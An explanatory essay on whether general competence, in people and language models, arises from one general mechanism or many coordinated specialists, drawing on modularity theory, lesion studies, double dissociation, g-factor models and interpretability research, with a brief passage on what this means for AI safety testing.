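# Whether general competence is made of coordinated narrow skills, and what treating a system as a black box hides

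## What it means for competence to be made of narrow skills

General competence is the ability to do many different kinds of task well. People have it, and increasingly so do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether this breadth comes from a few mechanisms that serve every task, many narrow abilities that work together, or a mixture of the two. The debate began with human minds and now also affects how people test AI systems for safety.

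Planning a trip seems to need many abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a person who asks an AI system for an itinerary, which the model puts together from what it has learned about geography, transport and cuisine. A fuller list would add reading a timetable, adding up costs, guessing what the traveller will enjoy, and writing clearly. Each of these is a skill, meaning an ability to do one kind of task. Performance alone defines a skill, so someone who reliably reads timetables has that skill, however they do it.

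Anyone can write such a list without knowing who or what does the planning. The list would be much the same for a travel agent and a language model, so it is poor evidence about how either one works. It describes the task, and the planner may have no parts that match its entries. One planner might work out the route and then the budget, while another might recall a similar trip and change the dates. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996) gives a clearer example in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. A student can find the price at which supply equals demand by finding where two curves cross on a diagram or by solving two equations. Both methods give the same answer through computations that have almost nothing in common.

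### Dividing tasks, learning skills and separating parts

People who describe competence as a collection of narrow skills may mean that tasks divide into subtasks, that the learner acquired the skills separately, or that separate parts of the system now carry them out. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) shows this with a small puzzle. A neural network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the exception. The task is designed to combine two tests, one for whether a shape is inside the other and one for whether they touch. But a network could solve it by comparing each image with a single stored template of "inside and touching", without having a separate part for either test.

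To find out which had happened, Lepori and colleagues searched each trained network for a subset of connections that could do one test and not the other, and then removed that subset. If the subset for the inside test was a real part, removing it should harm that test and leave the contact test largely intact. If the network relied on a template, removing the subset should harm both tests equally. Many networks contained fairly separate parts, though most did not split cleanly. These parts formed even though the researchers had trained the networks only on the combined rule.

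*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites an even simpler case of parts that were not learned separately. Researchers trained image networks on face recognition and object recognition together, and the networks split into two subnetworks, one for each. Recognising a face is not a step in recognising a mug, so there was also no larger task to divide. A traveller who learns the French word for "train" one summer and the Spanish word the next is an example of separate learning on its own. Saying either word has almost no subtasks, and a single memory could well hold both.

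The claim that a system is made of modules is stronger than the claim that its parts are functionally specialised. A module does one job and can be damaged or changed with little effect on other jobs. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor had further requirements, including that modules be largely inborn.) A functionally specialised part contributes much more to some tasks than to others, but it may still contribute to many.

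### Decomposition as a matter of degree

Few systems divide into parts that don't interact at all. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) described the more common case as near-decomposability, where interactions are strong within parts and weak between them.

His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls divide the building into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles in any one room agree, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, and rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference, then in suitable units

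dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

The rates are large between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small between neighbouring cubicles separated by a room wall, and zero between cubicles that share no wall. If the rates are arranged in a square table with cubicles from the same room listed together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some bound ε.

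Suppose a building has two rooms of two cubicles each, and heat is exchanged at a rate of 1 per hour inside each room and 0.01 per hour through the one stretch of wall that joins them. A temperature gap inside a room shrinks to a little over a third of its size in half an hour, while the gap between the rooms' averages takes about a hundred hours to shrink by the same proportion. Over short periods, each room therefore behaves almost as if the other were absent. Over long periods, each affects the other only through its average, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building will change. Simon calls a system with these two properties nearly decomposable.

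Decomposition is a matter of degree because nothing fixes how small ε has to be. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from aggregates that can be fully decomposed to integrated systems that cannot be decomposed at all. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) also uses continuous scales to measure how much the parts of a network specialise and how much tasks share them. For the trip planner, the useful question is how much its route-finding gets worse when something disturbs its budgeting.

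Simon also gave a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems to be common. A burglar trying to open a safe by chance would need about fifty billion billion tries if it had ten dials with a hundred settings each. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about five hundred. Evolution and problem-solving can also keep partial successes, so they reach solutions built from stable parts much sooner. This argument doesn't apply to a learner that gets feedback only on the finished whole.

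There are reasons to doubt how well the building models a mind. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, called its central assumption a little optimistic. Heat flow is linear, so weak links have slow and predictable effects. The links that cut across the parts of a complex system are nonlinear, and Cilliers thought nobody could say in general what they would do. Weak connections between parts are also not enough to give them separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compared networks with different degrees of structural separation and found that their modules specialized only when the separation was extreme.

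Even weak links can greatly affect performance, because coordination depends on them. Coordination means selecting skills, ordering them and passing information between them so that they serve one task. A planner has to choose a route before pricing it, and reconsider the route if the price is too high. *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2010) draws a related prediction from Simon's theory, that people's ability to switch rapidly between tasks should depend on how quickly the connections between brain modules can change.

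Once degrees are allowed, there are three broad positions on general competence:

- A single general mechanism does nearly all the work, a view whose supporters often cite the general factor, the one statistical dimension that summarises people's scores on many different tests.
- Many specialists do the work and coordination makes them useful together, an arrangement that Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as a collection of services would adopt by design.
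- General mechanisms, such as a powerful learning procedure, build specialists and call on them when a task needs them.

### The inside of a language model

Language models are useful test cases because researchers can inspect their internals and change them at will. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is a neural network, made of many small calculating units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. The neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into a new number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. The strengths of the connections between neurons are the network's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that no programmer writes the resulting skills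 by hand.

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and runs through every layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. Layers read from the stream and add their results to it. In simplified form,

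next stream = current stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the residual stream a shared communication channel. This doesn't fit Simon's building well, since whatever one layer adds is available to every later layer. But in a large model the stream has thousands of dimensions, and different kinds of information can occupy nearly independent directions within it.

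A circuit is a small set of internal parts that researchers believe causes a behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". One component matches the second "Aunt" to the first and locates the word that followed it. Another component copies "Sally" into the stream at the current position, and the model predicts "Sally".

Researchers test such accounts by ablation, which means switching off a part, or replacing its activity, to see what the model can no longer do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the method to a model meant as a controlled testbed, using 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. For the typical prompt, about 12 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the whole model gave to the next word. Switching off 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of one such word,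 "eat". But a set of parts can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. For some words, the model still made much the same prediction after the researchers removed the circuit, which suggests that it had a second route to the same answer.

A part can be a combination of neurons' activations rather than a set of neurons. Suppose that two neurons have activations x = a + b and y = a − b, where a serves one task and b another. Each neuron serves both tasks, but x + y depends only on a, and x − y only on b, so intervening on one of these combinations can disturb one task and spare the other. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this pattern in networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

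Their test was double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms the first ability and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing directions found by rotating the axes raised the score to 0.37, and using a looser linear transformation to find them raised it to 0.47. Saha and colleagues measured the damage on data they had held out from the search, which partly answers the worry that a search with this much freedom is bound to find some separation. At the least, evidence that no neuron is specialised does not establish that the computation is not modular.

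A model can also hold information about a category without having dedicated neurons for it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) sorted exam questions into four subject groups and searched 939,008 neurons in three language models for any with more than 60% of their activity across the four groups coming from just one. They found none, though the same method did find dedicated neurons for Spanish, Chinese, English and computer code. A simple classifier could still tell the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time.

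### Behaviour, mechanism and black boxes

Ablation is a method of mechanistic analysis, which infers how a system works by measuring and altering its internal parts. Behavioural analysis infers what a system can do, or how it works, from its performance. Black-box treatment, which describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, goes with the behavioural approach. The standard behavioural tool in AI is the benchmark, a set of test tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

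Performance alone is weak evidence about which parts a system has. A network that relied on a template could score perfectly on the inside-and-contact puzzle. Errors are no easier to interpret. Lepori and colleagues imagine a program that represents shape and colour separately and combines them, but starts from the assumption that blue things are rare. Given a blue circle, it may answer "red circle". Someone who saw only the answer might wrongly conclude that the program did not represent colour separately.

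Studying inputs and outputs more carefully helps only up to a point. The method LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs to estimate which features affected a particular decision. Sawant and Krejčí object that this leaves the internal computation unknown, and add that two classifiers of similar accuracy can yield quite different rankings of the important features.

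How a system's competence is organised matters for safety testing, though not for many other purposes. Testers cannot try every task, so they test some abilities and draw conclusions about others, and how far they can do so depends on how those abilities are produced. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could break into a company's computers, but has tested only its programming and general reasoning. If one mechanism produces all three abilities, poor scores on the first two are good evidence that the model would fail at the third. If separate specialists produce them, the model could be good at breaking in whatever its other scores are, and testing each skill separately would miss what the skills can do in combination. If general mechanisms build specialists as needed, the model might lack the skill on the day of the test and acquire it later.

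Training raises the same problem. Developers commonly shape a model's conduct by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, observes that such methods treat the model as a black box and give limited guarantees about new situations. Good conduct on familiar requests should carry over to unfamiliar ones if the model handles both with the same machinery, but if it uses different parts for each, training may never have changed the parts that handle unfamiliar requests.

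## Specialised and general systems in the human brain

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the modern debate about human minds in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that input systems, which turn signals from the eyes and ears into a description of the world, are modules, but that central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do, are not.

### Fodor's modules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a mental module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, starts automatically, works fast and gives simple outputs. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. A module also has its own fixed circuitry in the brain, fails in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth mark, informational encapsulation, mattered most to Fodor. An encapsulated system can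 use only its input and its own private store of information while it works. Fodor required a module to have most of these marks to an appreciable degree, but not all of them, so doing one job and breaking down independently was not enough.

The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, because their visual system can't use what they know. Encapsulation also helps to explain some of the other marks. A system that uses little information can finish quickly. One with no access to a person's wishes will run whether the person wants it to or not, as when English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.

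Fodor thought central thought was different because anything a person knows might be relevant to it. Someone deciding whether to take the train on Friday may need to consider a snow forecast, a news report about a strike or a friend's remark about a wedding, and no list made beforehand would cover every case. Fodor called this property isotropy. He also thought that the support for a belief depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes and on how simple the whole picture is, a property he called Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A system with both properties needs wide access to memory, which an encapsulated system lacks by definition. Fodor concluded that central systems are not modules, and he thought this was bad news for science because researchers would have no separate parts to study.

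He took both properties from how scientists test theories, and everyday thinking may range less widely. But the argument requires only that everyday thinking range fairly widely, which is hard to deny.

Critics have had more success against the other half of his view, that perception is encapsulated. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, although no single specialised system obviously handles both. Listeners who hear a word ending in "eel" with its first sound missing tend to hear "wheel" if the sentence is about an axle and "peel" if it is about an orange. Other findings have held up less well. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be further away, but the effect vanished in a follow-up study in which participants were told to report only how far away it looked. Perception probably uses some information from outside its specialised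 systems, though less than the boldest experiments suggested.

### Modules for thinking

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers extended the idea of modules to reasoning and planning, a view known as massive modularity. To make it plausible, its supporters had to loosen the definition of a module. Carruthers dropped Fodor's strict encapsulation and most of the other features, keeping mainly the ideas that a module can fail separately and that other systems cannot inspect its workings. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by functional specialisation alone. Loosening the definition makes massive modularity easier to accept but less informative about how the mind works. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers described the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

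Human ancestors had to solve the same problems again and again, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby argued that if special-purpose mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have produced many of them. Carruthers added that evolution can improve a complex system bit by bit only if its parts can change independently, an argument close to Simon's about the faulty safe.

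But some traits can't change independently. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental machinery that makes the body symmetrical, and similar constraints seem to prevent evolution from enlarging one brain area without changing the others. It is also unclear whether many specialised devices work better than a few general ones that can draw on a library of specialised programs.

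Carruthers also argued that a mind that checked every belief before each decision would never finish, so he inferred that the mind must consist of systems that can each reach only some of its information. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied that a process can have access to all the information as long as it leaves most of it unread. A reader with a good catalogue can use a library of a million books and open only three, even though the rest are available. And even if every part of the mind did have limited access to information, it would not follow that every part was a module.

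Fodor raised a different difficulty. If every part of central thought is a specialist, something has to send each piece of information to the right one, and that sender must itself handle every subject. H. Clark Barrett answered that the specialists could all read from a common pool, each reacting only to items that fit its template, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. This shows that specialists could coordinate without a general-purpose dispatcher, but it is not evidence that human brains work this way. Direct evidence of modules for high-level thought is scarce. For example, researchers have proposed a module for reasoning about social exchange, but people who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social difficulties.

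Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse holds that the brain uses the same regions for many different tasks. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought served only faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also helps recognise and sequence actions. This evidence counts against the idea that each module has a brain region to itself. Anderson points out, though, that two functions could still be separate if each used a different combination of shared regions.

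In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that infants begin with slight biases in what they attend to, and that modules form gradually as experience builds on those biases. Reading supports her view. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so any machinery that adults have specifically for reading must have developed as they learned.

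### The logic of double dissociation

Some of the best-known evidence that abilities are separate also comes from reading. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients whose reading was impaired after brain damage. KT could read all regular words and all invented ones, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". Readers have to remember how such words are pronounced. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

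KT's scores alone prove little, because irregular words may just be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Nobody would conclude that walking doesn't need the knee. WB's scores are hard to explain this way, because if one system read everything and irregular words strained it most, a patient who could no longer read invented words should have lost irregular words too. The natural conclusion is that the two abilities depend on at least partly different things. Many researchers inferred two routes for reading, one that looks up whole words in memory and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. On this account, KT had lost much of the first and WB had lost the second.

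Some pairs of patients seem to show a double dissociation without supporting the conclusion that the two tasks depend on separate systems. Suppose patient A scores 90% on one task and 70% on another, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. Each does better on a different task, but A outscores B on both, so B may just have more damage to the same system. That would happen if performance on the first task held up under light damage and then dropped sharply, while performance on the second declined steadily. A convincing double dissociation needs each patient to outscore the other on one of the tasks.

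### Double dissociations without modules

Even a convincing double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite patterns of impairment, does not prove that the brain has separate modules for the two abilities. Two patients, CAV and PW, differed in how well they read concrete words, such as "mug", and abstract words, such as "fact". CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, whereas PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. David Plaut reproduced this pattern in 1995 by damaging a neural network that had no part dedicated to either kind of word.

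Plaut used a network that Plaut and Shallice described in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). It had 32 units for the letters of a word and 98 for features of its meaning, with a small layer between them. A loop of "clean-up" units took a rough pattern of features and corrected it towards a meaning the network had learned. Concrete words had more features for the loop to use, so the network came to rely on the loop for those words. For abstract words, it relied more on the direct path from the letters. Removing connections along that path mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired its reading of concrete words.

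Every word used both pathways. Each pathway was functionally specialised, but neither was a module. McClelland and Lupyan remark in *Commentary on Thomas* that usual practice would still lead a researcher to infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete ones. Bullinaria thinks the result for the pathways differs from his own findings mainly in how people use the word "module".

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no intermediate layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each one ten times to make 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between the letters and the meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage a few simulated patients showed the reverse. A researcher who happened to see one patient of each kind could report a double dissociation,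 although both were damaged in the same set of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* draws a similar lesson from another network, where the apparent dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve.

Bullinaria objects that many such results come from networks that are too small. In a small network, losing a few connections can change the output drastically, so chance can make it lose either regular or irregular items. His larger networks lost irregular items first, because regular words reinforce one another in training and so survive more damage. For example, practice on "dint" improves a network's reading of "tint", while practice on "pint" makes it worse. A single network of this kind can explain KT but not WB, so WB is the more informative patient. However, Bullinaria allows that even a large network without modules can show a strong double dissociation if irregular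 words are common and regular words are rare, because frequent practice also protects a word.

How strongly a double dissociation counts as evidence therefore depends on what else could have produced it. Nick Chater takes much the same view, that each case should be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence. Studies of whole groups of patients avoid one of the weaknesses, because researchers can't pick out the two most striking cases from the tails of the distribution.

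### Networks for particular subjects and for hard problems

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers use it to compare brain activity during two tasks that differ in one respect. To find the language network, they compare reading sentences with reading lists of invented words. Reading sentences produces more activity in regions of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left. These regions are largely inactive when people solve problems that do not involve language.

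Thinking about other minds also has its own network. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) compared brain responses to stories about a person's false belief and stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something that no longer matches the world, but a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded more to the stories about beliefs. Jason Fischer and colleagues (2016) looked for a network that handles intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects will move. They showed people unstable towers of blue and yellow blocks and asked either which way a tower would fall or which colour it had more of. Predicting the fall produced more activity in certain frontal and parietal regions. Of the three cases, physics has the weakest evidence for a separate network, because these regions overlap with ones that respond to many other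 tasks.

The multiple-demand network is a set of regions on both sides of the brain that become more active when almost any task gets harder. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* places it in the outer and upper-middle parts of the frontal lobes, the front of the insula and a groove in the parietal lobe. One way to find it is to compare people's brain activity when they remember eight locations on a grid with their activity when they remember four. In the frontal lobes, the network lies right beside language regions. The boundaries vary from person to person, so averaging many brains can make the two systems look like one.

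A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Language tasks often activate both sides of the brain, for instance, but damage to the left side usually impairs language far more than damage to the right. Researchers therefore need to study patients with brain damage to find out which regions reasoning depends on.

### What damage does to reasoning

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with brain damage confined to particular areas. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems where past learning helps little. They measured it with timed puzzles, such as finding the odd one out among geometrical figures or sets of letters. They estimated each patient's score before the injury from age and a reading test, and used scans of healthy people to estimate how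 much of each patient's damage fell within each network.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more reasoning ability (a correlation of −0.30). Damage to the language network had no detectable effect on reasoning (0.04). The researchers also tested verbal fluency by asking patients to name as many words as they could beginning with a given letter. After removing the part of the fluency scores that reasoning could explain, the researchers found that damage to the language network predicted worse fluency (−0.28) and damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

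This double dissociation holds across a group, so it is harder to attribute to a few unusual cases. It is also some evidence against Carruthers's suggestion that language combines information from different specialised systems. However, the study excluded people with obvious language disorders, so it is a weak test of the effects of severe language loss. The correlation of 0.30 also means that damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the patients' loss of reasoning ability.

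A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), reached a different result. It gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people a 12-item test that involved choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Healthy people got 8.7 right on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well, while those with left frontal damage averaged 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made a significant difference to scores.

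The way Cipolotti and colleagues measured the extent of damage may explain part of the conflict. They used the percentage of a patient's damage that lay inside the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues measured how much of the network was destroyed. On the percentage measure, a small injury wholly inside the network would score 100%, while an injury ten times as large and half inside would score 50%, despite destroying five times as much of the network. Cipolotti and colleagues also compared patients with and without any damage to the network, but the groups were uneven, with 153 patients in one and 23 in the other. When they examined the network piece by piece, damage to one part, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores. Both studies tie reasoning to a limited set of regions, but they differ on whether the whole multiple-demand network matters or mainly its right frontal part.

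### How modules can form without a blueprint

If the brain does contain sharply separate parts, genes need not specify each one. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete showed in *Nature* in 2025 how such parts could organise themselves. Their main example was grid cells, neurons that fire in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves. Grid cells come in distinct groups, each with its own spacing between the places where its cells fire. Yet the cells' other known properties change smoothly across their brain region, with no boundaries between the groups.

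Their model combines a smooth gradient with competition between nearby cells. At each position x in the tissue, patterns of different spacing s compete, and the one that grows fastest wins. In simplified form,

growth(s, x) = F(s) + G(s, x)

F describes interactions that are the same everywhere and has several peaks, each at a different spacing. G changes gradually along the tissue. For some distance the same peak of F gives the fastest growth, and the spacing barely changes. Then G shifts far enough that a neighbouring peak gives the fastest growth, and the spacing jumps. In this process, which the researchers call peak selection, a smooth change in the cells produces a sharp boundary between groups.

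According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, the number of modules, or groups of grid cells, stays the same when the size of the system changes, so mice and humans could share one set of rules. The model also predicts that the modules' spacings follow simple ratios, and that biologists may find no gene whose activity jumps at the boundary between modules. It doesn't explain how the brain comes to divide language from reasoning, since all the modules do the same kind of work at different scales.

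Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that artificial neural networks with no anatomical divisions formed specialised groups of neurons for complex behaviour, such as following different rules in different contexts, but only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers could describe it. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced modular wiring with a training penalty based on the noisiness of real neurons. Both results fit Karmiloff-Smith's view that specialisation can result from learning.

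### Specialists and a system with broad use

The human evidence best supports a mixture of specialised systems and at least one system that serves many kinds of task. Damage to the language network reduces fluency but spares reasoning, which a single general mechanism would not explain. There is also evidence against specialised systems alone, because the same frontal and parietal regions respond to many different problems.

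Many tasks use the multiple-demand network, but they may not depend on it equally, and other systems may do most of the processing. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, cite earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence explained patients' difficulties on several standard laboratory tests but not on a task closer to everyday life. The network may contribute partly by coordinating other systems. In a study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Gläscher and colleagues linked general intelligence to frontal and parietal regions and to the nerve fibres that connect them. They suggested that it depends on links between systems for language, spatial thinking and short-term memory. If so, damage to these links could impair a patient's reasoning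 even if each specialised system were intact.

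## Why scores on different tests rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. On average, people with large vocabularies also have better memories and solve spatial puzzles better. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50.

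Scores on different tests rise together in language models even more strongly than in people. Several very different arrangements of parts would produce these correlations, even though they look like evidence that a single general mechanism accounts for most of the performance.

### How researchers extract a general factor

Psychologists summarise a positive manifold with a general factor, which in humans they call *g*. One common way to find it is to compute the first principal component. Researchers rescale the scores on each test so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person:

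G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here zᵢ is a person's rescaled score on test i, k is the number of tests, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The k rescaled scores have a total variance of k, so if G has a variance of λ, it carries a share λ/k of the total. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the weights are equal and

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ten tests that correlate at 0.45 give a share of just over 50%, while ten uncorrelated tests give 10%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share for human tests is usually 40 to 60%. Another method, factor analysis, excludes the variation unique to each test, so it gives a lower figure, 45% for the ten correlated tests.

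A general factor has to appear whenever all the correlations are positive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, illustrates this with cars. Price, weight, length, engine size and number of seats tend to rise together, so an analysis of car models produces a leading factor that is essentially the car's size. That factor doesn't correspond to any part of the car. Shalizi also generated random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, although no common cause had produced the correlations. A large general factor therefore restates the fact that the correlations are strong and doesn't explain why.

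### Spearman's single cause and Thomson's many

Spearman thought that each score was the sum of a general ability, an ability specific to that test, and noise. If the specific abilities are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through the general one. The correlation between tests i and j is then aᵢaⱼ, where aᵢ is the correlation between test i and the general ability. For any four tests, it follows that

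r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. Spearman's own data came close to this pattern. Larger and more varied collections of tests did not, because some tests correlate more strongly with each other than a single shared ability would explain. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors beneath *g*, such as one for acquired knowledge and one for solving unfamiliar problems.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind contains a large number N of small elements, which Thomson called bonds. They are independent, so a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements. One test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q.

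If people's strength in each element has a variance of 1, the two scores have variances of pN and qN. The chance that both tests use a given element is pq, so on average they share pqN elements. These shared elements are the only reason for the scores to vary together, so the expected covariance is also pqN. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

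With 1,000 elements and two tests that each use 500, the tests share about 250, and the correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Psychologists find about the same correlation in people, yet none of these elements is a general ability. A test that uses 80% of the elements and one that uses 20% would correlate at 0.4. Tests that use more elements correlate more strongly with all the others, so they seem to depend more on *g*. Thomson's correlations also satisfy Spearman's equation, since both sides equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), where each p is the fraction of the elements that one test uses.

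Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, of which only three contributed to every test. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 imaginary people. The average over a thousand runs was 29%. The scores from the first run also passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. As Shalizi concedes, real intelligence tests fail that check, so the basic version of Thomson's model is too simple, as Spearman's was. Real tests presumably draw on some abilities in groups.

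Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) found in *Measuring mental capacity* that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. He argues that elements that can contribute to any test are already pieces of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain.

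In Thomson's model, a person's total strength across all the elements correlates with each test just as *g* would. But the two models still differ on what parts a mind has, because Thomson's total is a sum over many separate elements. Damage to some elements would spare any test that did not use them, whereas damage to a single general ability would affect every test that relied on it.

Another of Tredoux's objections is harder to answer. Thomson's model explains why scores correlate, but it only sums the effects of separate elements and leaves out coordination. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so many small abilities could not solve them unless something divided up the work and combined the partial answers.

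### Abilities that help one another

Abilities could also correlate without having any parts in common. A child who reads more learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that the positive manifold comes from many such beneficial interactions during development, a theory known as mutualism. Its equations resemble those that ecologists use for species that help each other grow. With two abilities, development settles at the point where

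x₁ = k₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the adult levels of the two abilities, k₁ and k₂ are the levels each would have reached alone, and m measures how much each helps the other. If k₁ and k₂ vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, the adult abilities have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). Even modest help, with m = 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.47. A psychologist who tested only adults would see a correlation of the usual size between two abilities that started out independent.

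In 2016, the psychologists Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway set out process overlap theory. Like Thomson, they began with shared processes, but they proposed that the more general ones can act as bottlenecks. Every test requires processes specific to its subject, such as knowledge of words or shapes. Many tests also require general processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Someone who keeps losing track of intermediate results will struggle with both long sums and logic puzzles, however good their arithmetic or vocabulary. In Thomson's model, by contrast, strength in one element can make up for weakness in another.

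Krakauer groups Thomson, van der Maas, and Kovács and Conway together because they all accept *g* as a statistic but deny that it is a single cause. Of their theories, Kovács and Conway's process overlap theory probably fits the evidence from brain damage best. The multiple-demand network could supply some of the shared processes, while specialised systems such as the language network supply others. Process overlap theory is also the closest of the three to Spearman's view. If a few shared processes limit performance on nearly every test, the remaining disagreement with Spearman is largely about whether general ability is one thing or several.

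### The general factor among language models

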